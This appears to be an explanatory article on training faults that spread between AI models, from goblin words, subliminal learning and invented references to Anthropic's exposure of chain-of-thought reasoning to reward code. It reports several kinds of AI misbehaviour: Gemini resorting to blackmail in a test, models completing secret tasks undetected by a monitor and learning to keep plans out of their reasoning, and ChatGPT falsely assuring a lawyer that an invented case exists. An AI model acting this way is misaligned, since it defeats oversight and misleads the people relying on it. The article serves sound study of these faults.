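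OpenAI noticed the goblins in November 2025 and had connected them with the Nerdy personality by mid-March 2026, when it retired Nerdy. Finding the cause therefore took about four months, compared with about four weeks for the Anthropic fault that sent requests to the wrong servers. Low priority probably explains much of the difference, since OpenAI started its second analysis only after the habit became much more obvious in GPT-5.4.

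In the meantime, OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 in November to GPT-5.5 by the end of April, roughly one step in the version number every six weeks. If new models start training about as often as they come out, about three will start during a four-month search and at most one during a four-week search. A company that doubles its pace of releases must halve its search time to keep the number of affected models the same.

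OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the odd words. It never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Retiring the personality had reduced these mentions in one version of GPT-5.4, but a third of the earlier mentions had come from other settings. OpenAI also removed the reward signal, which helps only models trained afterwards.

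OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning creatures as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI gave no figures for how well it works.

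### Does filtering the data work?

For a lasting fix, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Its account covers no model trained entirely after this change, so the goblin episode cannot show whether the filter works. Filtering for every suspicious animal would also have deleted legitimate examples, including most uses of "frog" in the data.

Google DeepMind researchers who study how models work internally tested the same kind of remedy on Gemini in 2026. They trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. They kept the prompts the same but varied the *teacher* model that supplied the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model showed two of the Gemini family's peculiarities. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail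 in a highly contrived test scenario. With answers from other companies' models, these traits largely disappeared.

The researchers then focused on the prompts closest to each trait. For the doubts about the year, these were the 734 prompts to which either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 prompts with role play in an answer. When the researchers deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the trait hardly changed. When they kept the prompts but replaced Gemini's answers to them with another model's, the trait disappeared. The researchers think the student used Gemini's related behaviour in the thousands of remaining answers to infer how Gemini would behave on the deleted prompts.

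A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on which model had written the answers, so one explanation will not cover every inherited habit. The team published these results as an informal, preliminary update.

If the same remedy works for goblins as for the doubts about the year, OpenAI would do better to rewrite the affected answers in plainer language than to delete them. The analogy is loose, because a favourite word may be easier to unlearn than a belief about the date, and because OpenAI also removed the reward that had encouraged the habit, which has no counterpart in the Gemini experiment.

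### Traits that leave no visible sign in the data

A word filter can catch a trait only if it is visible in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The experimenters give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue short sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction, yet it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

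Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In that study, models passed on harmful behaviour as well as a preference for particular animals. Language models could not identify the animal from the numbers, so asking a model to inspect the data would not have revealed the preference.

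Later experiments have given mixed results on how robust the effect is. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87% of the time when those weights were frozen and training could change only a tiny add-on. This add-on method, called LoRA, is a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and the size of the add-on is its *rank*.

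More data also strengthened the effect. With 500,000 different sequences, full training passed on the preference strongly too. For the larger add-ons, 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suspect that a fondness for cats is a simple change that fits all the numbers at once, so a student with little room to change, or with too many examples to memorise, tends to settle on it. They reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the 87% is a best case rather than an estimate for a typical training run.

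The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also explains why the two groups disagreed. Nief and colleagues found that the preference passed best at middle ranks and disappeared under full training, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues reproduced that pattern with a single learning rate for all ranks, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most.

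Another result from Nief and colleagues matters for detection, and the dispute does not affect it. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under the student's standard instruction, which identifies it as Qwen, made by Alibaba. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the same instruction and in 12.9% with no instruction, not far from the untrained model's 8.9%. When a student was trained and tested under an instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, the rate was as high as 97.9%, but it was 0.9% when that same student was tested under the Qwen instruction. A company could therefore miss an inherited trait almost completely if it tests a model under different instructions from those the model will have in use.

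### Why teacher and student need the same base model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction. That shift makes the teacher more likely to talk about owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate the numbers learns the same shift, and so becomes fond of owls too. In a model with different weights, the same pattern of numbers corresponds to a different direction or to none.

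Their experiments support this account. When they restored the student's original activations along only the learned direction, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Of 16 animals, the shift could not directly produce a preference for four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and those preferences did not pass to the student either. A shift taken from one model helped to predict numbers written by that model, while shifts from Olmo made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

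Feng and colleagues found that preferences can transfer through numbers even between different base models, though only weakly. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter is meant to remove every answer that hints at the preference, yet the preference can still reach a model from another family. Later investigators found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of the preference that readers could often spot, so the transfer may have more to do with what the filter missed than with a hidden signal.

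Subliminal learning also fails often. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that instructing the teacher model produced meaningful transfer in only one of four tested models, and that a whole statement such as "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer. An animal preference is among the simplest traits, and a goblin habit is almost as simple.

The goblin references could pass between models without a hidden channel because they appeared openly in the fine-tuning data. But OpenAI did not state whether GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 share a base model. If they do, a preference for creatures could in principle also pass through answers that mention none. The Google DeepMind team thinks its results need a different explanation, because the traits passed even though Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights.

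Developers may be able to detect such traits before they train on the data. If a teacher model wrote the data under a certain instruction, then mathematically no other instruction predicts the data as well on average. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) therefore searches for the instruction that fits best. It first optimises a string of numbers that takes the place of the instruction, then prompts the model to put that string into words, and keeps the sentences that make the data most predictable.

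In 20 runs on number sequences from four animal-loving teachers, this method named the right animal 18 times. An earlier method it builds on named it 7 times, and seven other search methods never did. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, the method began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the students began to prefer it. It was much less reliable when the experimenters had put the preference directly into the teacher's activations instead of giving the teacher an instruction. Real fine-tuning data also contain many intended traits, and a search for the single best description could easily return one of those.

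### A phrase with no owner

Hidden traits mostly stay within one family of models, so the company that trains the family can look for them. But the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is readable text on public web pages, so any developer's model can learn it, whatever base model it was built on. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that many companies train on the same free collection of web pages.

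The phrase came from faulty scans of the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* and, independently, from a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy," a standard laboratory technique. Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology found that the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, used "vegetative" instead of "scanning" in English captions and abstracts.

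Because the phrase can also come from a translation slip, it is hard to tell how many of the 22 papers got it from a language model. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who tracks suspicious papers, told Retraction Watch (2025) that a model might have picked up the phrase from a scan and passed it into machine-written text, which other papers then plagiarised. But most of the articles in his search had authors from Iran, which a translation slip could explain. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which fits both Magazinov's theory and plain copying from earlier papers.

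Snoswell and colleagues had models continue fragments of the original papers. With GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the text of the faulty scan, but weaker evidence that it would suggest the phrase to a chemist who asked for help with a methods section, because a fragment of the page that contains the error is the prompt most likely to produce it.

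Finding even this much took nearly two and a half years. The first notice was the pseudonymous chemist's November 2022 comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Snoswell and colleagues published their tests in April 2025. OpenAI had needed about four months for the goblins, but it had access to its own conversations, reward signals and training data. Outsiders could only prompt the finished models and compare what was publicly known about their training sets.

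No single party can remove the phrase everywhere it appears. The journal's archive could correct the scans, but copies of the faulty text would stay in CommonCrawl, the web collection from which the models probably learned it. CommonCrawl holds millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large technology companies can process. Model developers could filter it, but OpenAI and many others do not disclose exactly what they train on, so outsiders cannot check whether they have. Copyright takedowns have also hampered researchers who tried to reconstruct some of the training sets. Models already in use will keep reproducing the phrase until their developers retrain or replace them.

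Publishers control only their own papers, and they responded differently. Springer Nature retracted a paper containing the phrase in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and odd wording. The Swiss publisher MDPI corrected another to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the phrase as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although its paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

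Automated screening has since made new cases easier to find. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million articles a week for known warning signs, which now include the phrase. Like the search for "goblin", it finds only words that someone has already noticed. Invented references, which a later section covers, can enter training data by the same route, but a list of known phrases does little to catch them because each new one is worded differently.

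## Training faults that the usual measurements did not show

Some training faults leave nothing odd in a model's answers for users to notice, unlike the hidden reward that encouraged ChatGPT to mention goblins, which anyone could count. Two such faults were found in code that companies and researchers use to train successive models. At Anthropic, an error gave the code that scored the models access to their written reasoning. In a free Hugging Face library, a formula used the wrong average. Both faults affected models trained with that code, and neither seems to have shown up in the usual training measurements.

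### Reasoning that reached the reward code

Recent models often write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text sometimes includes plans to cheat or misbehave, so developers check it for such plans. Developers try not to let the text affect the reward, because a model that gets less reward whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Anthropic uses the term *Goodharting* for the wider problem, in which a model trained on a test learns to do well on it in a narrow way and its score no longer predicts how it behaves elsewhere.

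Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, dated 7 April 2026, assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers. The report discloses that a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task). The error occurred in three groups of tasks: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The same error also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

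Exposing the reasoning does not always change the reward. If the code only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the model earns the same score whatever it wrote beforehand. But Anthropic says the exposed reasoning sometimes went to preference models, which rate text roughly as people would. A preference model that receives a plan to fake a result may well give the episode a lower score, and training then discourages the model from writing such plans. Anthropic does not give separate figures for these episodes and those scored by simpler code, so the reasoning could have affected the reward in well under 8% of episodes.

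### Two earlier exposures

Anthropic had made this kind of error before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, lists two other cases (CoT stands for chain of thought). With the earlier model Opus 4, confusion inside Anthropic about whether it wanted to keep reasoning out of the reward seems to have led to the exposure of the model's reasoning. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training.

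Anthropic reported that small error in the system card for Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. The larger error was also in that model, but apparently no one had noticed it yet. If it affected about the same share of episodes in Opus 4.6 as in Mythos Preview, it was at least 800 times as common as the small one.

In describing the larger error, Anthropic does not say when it began or how it was discovered. The detection delay and the time to cause are therefore unknown, and the known dates allow only a rough bound. The error was in place by February 2026, when the company released Opus 4.6, and the public learned of it about two months later. Anthropic may have found it some time before the disclosure, but too late to keep it out of Mythos Preview.

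During this period, Anthropic examined its tasks before training for ways to earn reward by cheating and for instructions that did not match the reward, and it fixed numerous problems. During training, monitors examined the episodes for bad behaviour. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of this monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. These checks covered the tasks and the model's conduct, but the fault was in what the reward code received. An episode looks the same from outside whether or not that code received the reasoning.

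### What a check would have cost

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have found the larger error with little effort by inspecting the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. With 8% of episodes exposed, such a sample would contain eight exposed episodes on average, and the chance that it contained none is about one in 4,000. The smaller error exposed only 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 episodes.

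An inspector must also know what to look for. Someone checking only whether the rewards were fair could read all eight episodes and see nothing wrong. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test. Engineers take a finished episode, change only the reasoning, and run the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. This test can run on far more episodes than a person can read.

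Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would take one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would take a couple of person-weeks. It guesses that many teams built training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The author calls this guess wild speculation, and outsiders cannot test it. The sampling argument depends only on the 8% figure, not on this guess.

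Redwood worries mainly about later models. It expects companies to hand much of their development work to AI systems, which are likely to miss faults of this kind, while people have less time to check each step. But it does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's case that its models are safe relies little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

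Anthropic had reached a partly similar verdict in its own risk report. It identified errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and judged that they posed no significant safety risk at current capability levels, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic did not dispute that the process had failed, but how much the failure matters for models already in use remains an open question.

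### The effect on the models

Anthropic does not know whether the exposure changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, or to keep information out of its written reasoning.

The test results do not clearly show an effect of the error. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so its reasoning text does not seem to contain hidden meaning there. In another test, a model must complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8%, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. But those include Opus 4.6, which had the same error, so the error alone cannot explain the rise. Mythos Preview is also much more capable in general.

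A third test measured whether models could protect a password through a long conversation. Opus 4.6 did best, while Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.5 did worse by similar amounts. Anthropic does not list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so these results also do not separate exposed models from unexposed ones. As with ChatGPT's effect on forecasters, there is no proper comparison group. Only a second version of Mythos Preview, trained in the same way but without the error, could isolate the error's effect.

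A Redwood researcher suspects that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He does not think the accidental exposures are the main cause. Claude models sometimes do part of their thinking in the visible answer, which training does score, and habits learned there may carry over to the chain of thought. A new model may also pick up such habits early in training, when it learns from transcripts of its predecessors.

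Anthropic acknowledges this second route. Mythos Preview learned early on from the transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If the error changed how Opus 4.6 writes its reasoning, later models could pick up the change from its transcripts even after Anthropic corrected the reward code. OpenAI's goblins spread between models in much the same way, but OpenAI could search its data for a word, and a thought that a model left out can't be found that way.

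Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. It relies on indirect evidence, namely how openly those models describe plans to misbehave and what it has heard about the company's efforts. A small exposure at OpenAI could be as hard to see from outside as the one at Anthropic.

It is easy to expose a model's reasoning to the reward function. TRL, Hugging Face's library for the later stages of training, passes the model's whole output to that function, according to the documentation in *grpo_trainer.py*. One of the recipes in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* allows outputs of 32,768 tokens to make room for a long chain of thought. Developers who want to keep the reasoning out of the score have to remove it themselves, and some may not try because they don't plan to use it for monitoring.

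### A wrong average in a public library

The second fault was in TRL's own code for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Some versions also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself. The penalty measures this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which the first section used to measure evidence.

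Training often reuses answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. To correct for this, the code multiplies each token's terms by a ratio, the probability that the current model gives the token divided by the probability that the older version gave it. A token that has become twice as likely has a ratio of 2. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, also offers a sequence-level option, which replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean over the whole answer. For two tokens, this is the square root of the product of their ratios.

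*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that the fault affected people who chose the sequence-level option. With this option, the code used the answer's average ratio to correct the drift penalty as well, but that correction needed a separate ratio for each token.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with ratios of 2 and 0.5 and drift from the reference model of 0.3 and 0.1. The correct penalty is 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. The faulty code uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1, for both tokens, so it gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40. If the two drift values were swapped, the correct penalty would be 0.35, but the faulty code would still give 0.40. The faulty penalty is therefore too weak for some answers and too strong for others, and the error is largest when the ratios within an answer vary most.

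The training figures did not reveal this fault. Training reduces a number called the *loss*, even when the code calculates that number incorrectly. Bajaj reports that in affected runs the loss fell normally, rewards rose as expected and benchmark scores looked plausible. A contributor found the fault by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The formula in that specification has a ratio for each token.

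Nobody knows how many training runs the fault affected. Bajaj writes that any GRPO run with the sequence-level option would have had it before the fix, but this is probably too broad. For the method that introduced sequence-level ratios, Hugging Face recommends setting the weight of the drift penalty to zero, and the fault has no effect at that setting. The library's recipes that do use the penalty typically give it a weight of 0.001. Bajaj's account does not compare models trained with and without the fault, so there is no direct evidence that any model became noticeably worse.

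Anyone who keeps an old version of the library still has the fault. A model trained before the fix also stays unchanged unless its owner retrains it, and the owner may have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Something to compare the code with

Bajaj calls this kind of failure *evaluation blindness*, in which a system fails while every measurement in use looks healthy. It can also occur when a model learns to exploit weaknesses in its reward signal. In experiments by Gao and colleagues that Bajaj cites, a second reward model stood in for human judgement, and its scores for the answers eventually fell while the reward used in training kept rising. The reward and the loss cannot reveal this, so the answers have to be judged by a standard that was not used in training.

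Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have caught the TRL fault without an outside specification. That is right about the loss and the reward, but a simple software test could have caught the fault earlier. A programmer who calculated the penalty for two tokens by hand, as above, and compared it with the library's result would have seen the mismatch. The test works only if the programmer starts from the published formula, because a test copied from the code repeats the code's mistakes.

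Comparing two libraries does not show which one is correct. TRL can pass the loss calculation to Liger-Kernel, a separate library of faster routines. Liger-Kernel used a ratio for each token in the drift penalty, and its own tests passed because they used the same formula. A contributor noticed that TRL used the average instead, assumed TRL was correct, and proposed changing Liger-Kernel to match. By Bajaj's account, this would have replaced the right formula with the wrong one. The two libraries would then have agreed, so later comparisons between them would not have revealed the error.

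Errors were easier to find in TRL than in Anthropic's reward code because TRL's source is public and the formula it was meant to follow was written down. At Anthropic, only employees could inspect what the reward code received, and outsiders know of the error because the company chose to disclose it. When Anthropic trained Opus 4, it had not yet decided whether to keep reasoning out of the reward, so an engineer who noticed the reward code receiving reasoning would have had no clear rule to check it against.

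## Invented references in science and in court

A contributor found the fault in Hugging Face's training library by comparing the code with a published formula. References to articles and court rulings are easier to check, because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. Yet language models often invent references, with plausible titles, the names of real authors and convincing page numbers. An invented reference is a kind of *hallucination*, the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

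Models from many companies invent references, so this is a shared error even though two users rarely get the same invented reference. How long an invented reference goes undetected depends mainly on whether anybody has a reason to look it up.

### Counting the excess of missing titles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. The rest were a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

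The team searched two large catalogues of academic work for each cited title and found 95.1% of them. For the rest, a small language model removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. The team then looked these up in Google Scholar.

A reference that fails all these searches may still be genuine, since its title may be misprinted or its journal obscure. The share of unmatched references was stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it as invented. If 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now, the excess is 400 in every 100,000 references. The method can't identify which 400 of the 1,400 unmatched references are invented.

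The share of unmatched references began to rise in 2023 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.39% on arXiv. On SSRN, which hosts work in the social sciences, law and the humanities, it was 1.91%, or about one in 52.

Across the four collections, this came to about 12,700 invented references in August 2025. The team estimates 146,932 for the whole year. That estimate is less precise than it looks, because it assumes that the trend continued from September to December. PubMed Central also accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August figure, and the team had checked only one in ten papers there.

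Other evidence links the rise to language models. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts had more signs of machine-assisted writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44). Careless authors might both use chatbots more and check their sources less, so the correlation alone proves little. But there were careless authors before 2022 too, when the share of unmatched references was not rising.

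The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with unmatched references making up at most a tenth of the list rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Invented references are hard to find by sampling when each paper has only a few. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reader who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

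Authors who cite invented work tend to be new to research. On arXiv, they had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, so they were less likely to know their field well enough to find a title suspicious. Their output has since almost doubled relative to the comparison group's. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, and a famous name probably makes a false title more convincing.

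### What moderators and reviewers let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of all invented references get past moderation. The moderators do not audit reference lists, and they keep out invented references mostly by rejecting papers with other weaknesses.

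Journals removed even fewer. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some of the unmatched titles may have been genuine works missing from the catalogues, which an editor would rightly leave in, so the true share of invented references that survived could be somewhat lower. The comparison also leaves out preprints that no journal in the archive accepted.

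If both rates applied in sequence, 67 of every 100 invented references would pass moderation and then peer review. This is only a rough guide, because the team measured one rate on arXiv and the other on bioRxiv.

Choosing a higher-impact journal gives only limited protection against invented references. Among PubMed Central journals, the top tenth by impact had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

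### When a false title appears in a search engine

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented title can get an entry once a published paper cites it. The next author who searches for the title finds the entry and may take it as proof that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries, which match no real publication, have multiplied since 2024 in all four collections.

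This also weakens their audit. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar had consistent evidence that several papers cited the same title. This rule avoids rejecting real works that are missing from the catalogues, but it also accepts an invented reference that enough authors have copied. The audit is therefore most likely to miss the invented references that have spread furthest, which is one reason to treat its estimate as a minimum.

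Authors often take references from earlier papers, so a false title can spread even if no chatbot produces it again. Developers also train models on these open collections, and a later model may learn the title, as models learned "vegetative electron microscopy".

### A second audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*. They examined 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Among the 97.1 million references they could verify, they found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers.

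The rate rose as steeply as in the larger audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Both teams place the sharpest increase in mid-2024. Topaz's team points out that a paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so work written with chatbots would reach the archive late. But preprint servers have no such delay, and the rise there was steepest at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the increase came from newer tools that search the web and compile references automatically. Neither team tested its explanation.

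The two audits' estimates of invented references differ by a factor of about 27. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao's sample averaged 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of that year.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the teams checked references. Zhao's team searched for titles. Topaz's team looked up each reference by its identifier, a number that a publisher or database assigns to a work, and checked whether the titles matched. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so this method can catch it only if the reference carries another work's identifier. About 29 million of the 126 million references in the papers were not verified, and many invented ones may be among them.

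Topaz's team also filtered its results to avoid false accusations. It reported a *precision* of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references its system flagged as invented really were. If that applies to the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 were wrongly flagged. Precision doesn't measure *recall*, the share of all invented references that a method finds. A checker that flags only the most blatant of many invented references has perfect precision but very low recall.

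Zhao's method has the opposite weakness, because it counts any other increase in unmatched references after 2022 as invention. For example, if one more reference in every 1,000 now lacks a match because authors are citing work too recent to be in the catalogues, that would account for more than a third of the 0.27%. The team ran several checks for such causes and reports that its estimates barely changed. Its figure is the better estimate of the total, while the list from Topaz's team is more useful to an editor who needs to know which papers to correct.

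Journals that buy or build automatic checkers will face the same trade-off. Suppose a tool catches every invented reference but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. In 100,000 references, 270 of them invented, it would raise 270 correct alarms and 997 false ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be wrong. Earlier audits that used detection tools usually reported tens or hundreds of suspected cases, and Zhao and colleagues note that people often have to sort out the false positives by hand.

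Both audits check only for titles that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it does not make, and there is still no reliable way to find such references at scale.

### From papers to treatment

Some of the invented references concern medical treatment. Topaz's team could check 30 of the references in a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for rerouting urine, and found that 18 were false. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists and gave 2023 or 2024 as the year of publication. Doctors use review articles to learn what a body of research has found, and invented references were 57% more common in these than in other types of paper (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000).

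Topaz warned that clinicians and the people who write clinical guidelines cannot know that some of the evidence they rely on does not exist. Invented references could plausibly reach guidelines this way, but his figures cover papers and do not trace any invented reference into a guideline. A guideline panel would discover a missing study if it read every study it cited, but it might not if it trusted a review's summary of 80 studies.

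Language models may not be the only cause of invented references. The team found signs of *paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, though these may use chatbots too. Two people were core authors on 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025. Together, the papers had 15 invented references, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria.

The team asked publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. When an invented reference undermines a paper's conclusions, the team wants the paper corrected or retracted.

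### Two weeks in *Mata v. Avianca*

Lawyers cite earlier rulings much as scientists cite earlier studies, and in 2023 a New York case drew wide attention to invented rulings. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed rulings that extended the deadline.

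The research service at the lawyer's firm gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a powerful search engine. He asked it for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. Judge Castel (2023) wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that "the chatbot complied by making them up". The order gives the date of each step that followed.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Days since filing |
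|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Mata's lawyers file a submission that cites the invented rulings | 0 |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers write that they cannot find most of the cited cases, and list seven | 14 |
| 11–12 April | The court, which has also searched in vain, orders copies of nine rulings | 41–42 |
| 25 April | Mata's lawyers file excerpts of all but one | 55 |
| 4 May | The court orders the lawyer who signed the submission to explain why it should not punish him | 64 |
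| 25 May | Schwartz admits that ChatGPT supplied the false cases | 85 |
| 22 June | The court imposes a penalty of $5,000 on two lawyers and their firm | 113 |

The detection delay was 14 days. Finding the cause took another 71 days, mostly because the lawyers who knew the cause did not disclose it. Schwartz had looked for one of the rulings, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He told the court that he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case was real and available in the main legal databases. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the submission, had read it only for style.

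The *Varghese* citation was easy to check because a legal citation gives the volume and page of a printed series. The page given belongs to a real, unrelated case, and the docket number on the false ruling also belonged to another lawsuit. The ruling's text refers to a woman suing over a death and then, without explanation, to a man who had missed a flight because of overbooking.

The invented rulings spread even in the few weeks when they were under scrutiny. *Varghese* cited several other cases that do not exist. When Schwartz and his firm hired lawyers to defend them, the first version of the defence listed three of the false cases among its authorities, though the lawyers soon noticed and corrected the error.

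Mata's lawyers never withdrew the original submission. Castel ordered them to write to their client and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented ruling. He found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's objection.

### The growing count of court decisions

Willison (2025), who wrote about the Mata case at the time, recalled expecting the story to keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, but it did not. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded two early totals. Charlotin gave a third in *AI Hallucination Cases*, and the legal-data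 company Vaquill (2026) reported the most recent.

| Date | Decisions listed | New entries per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

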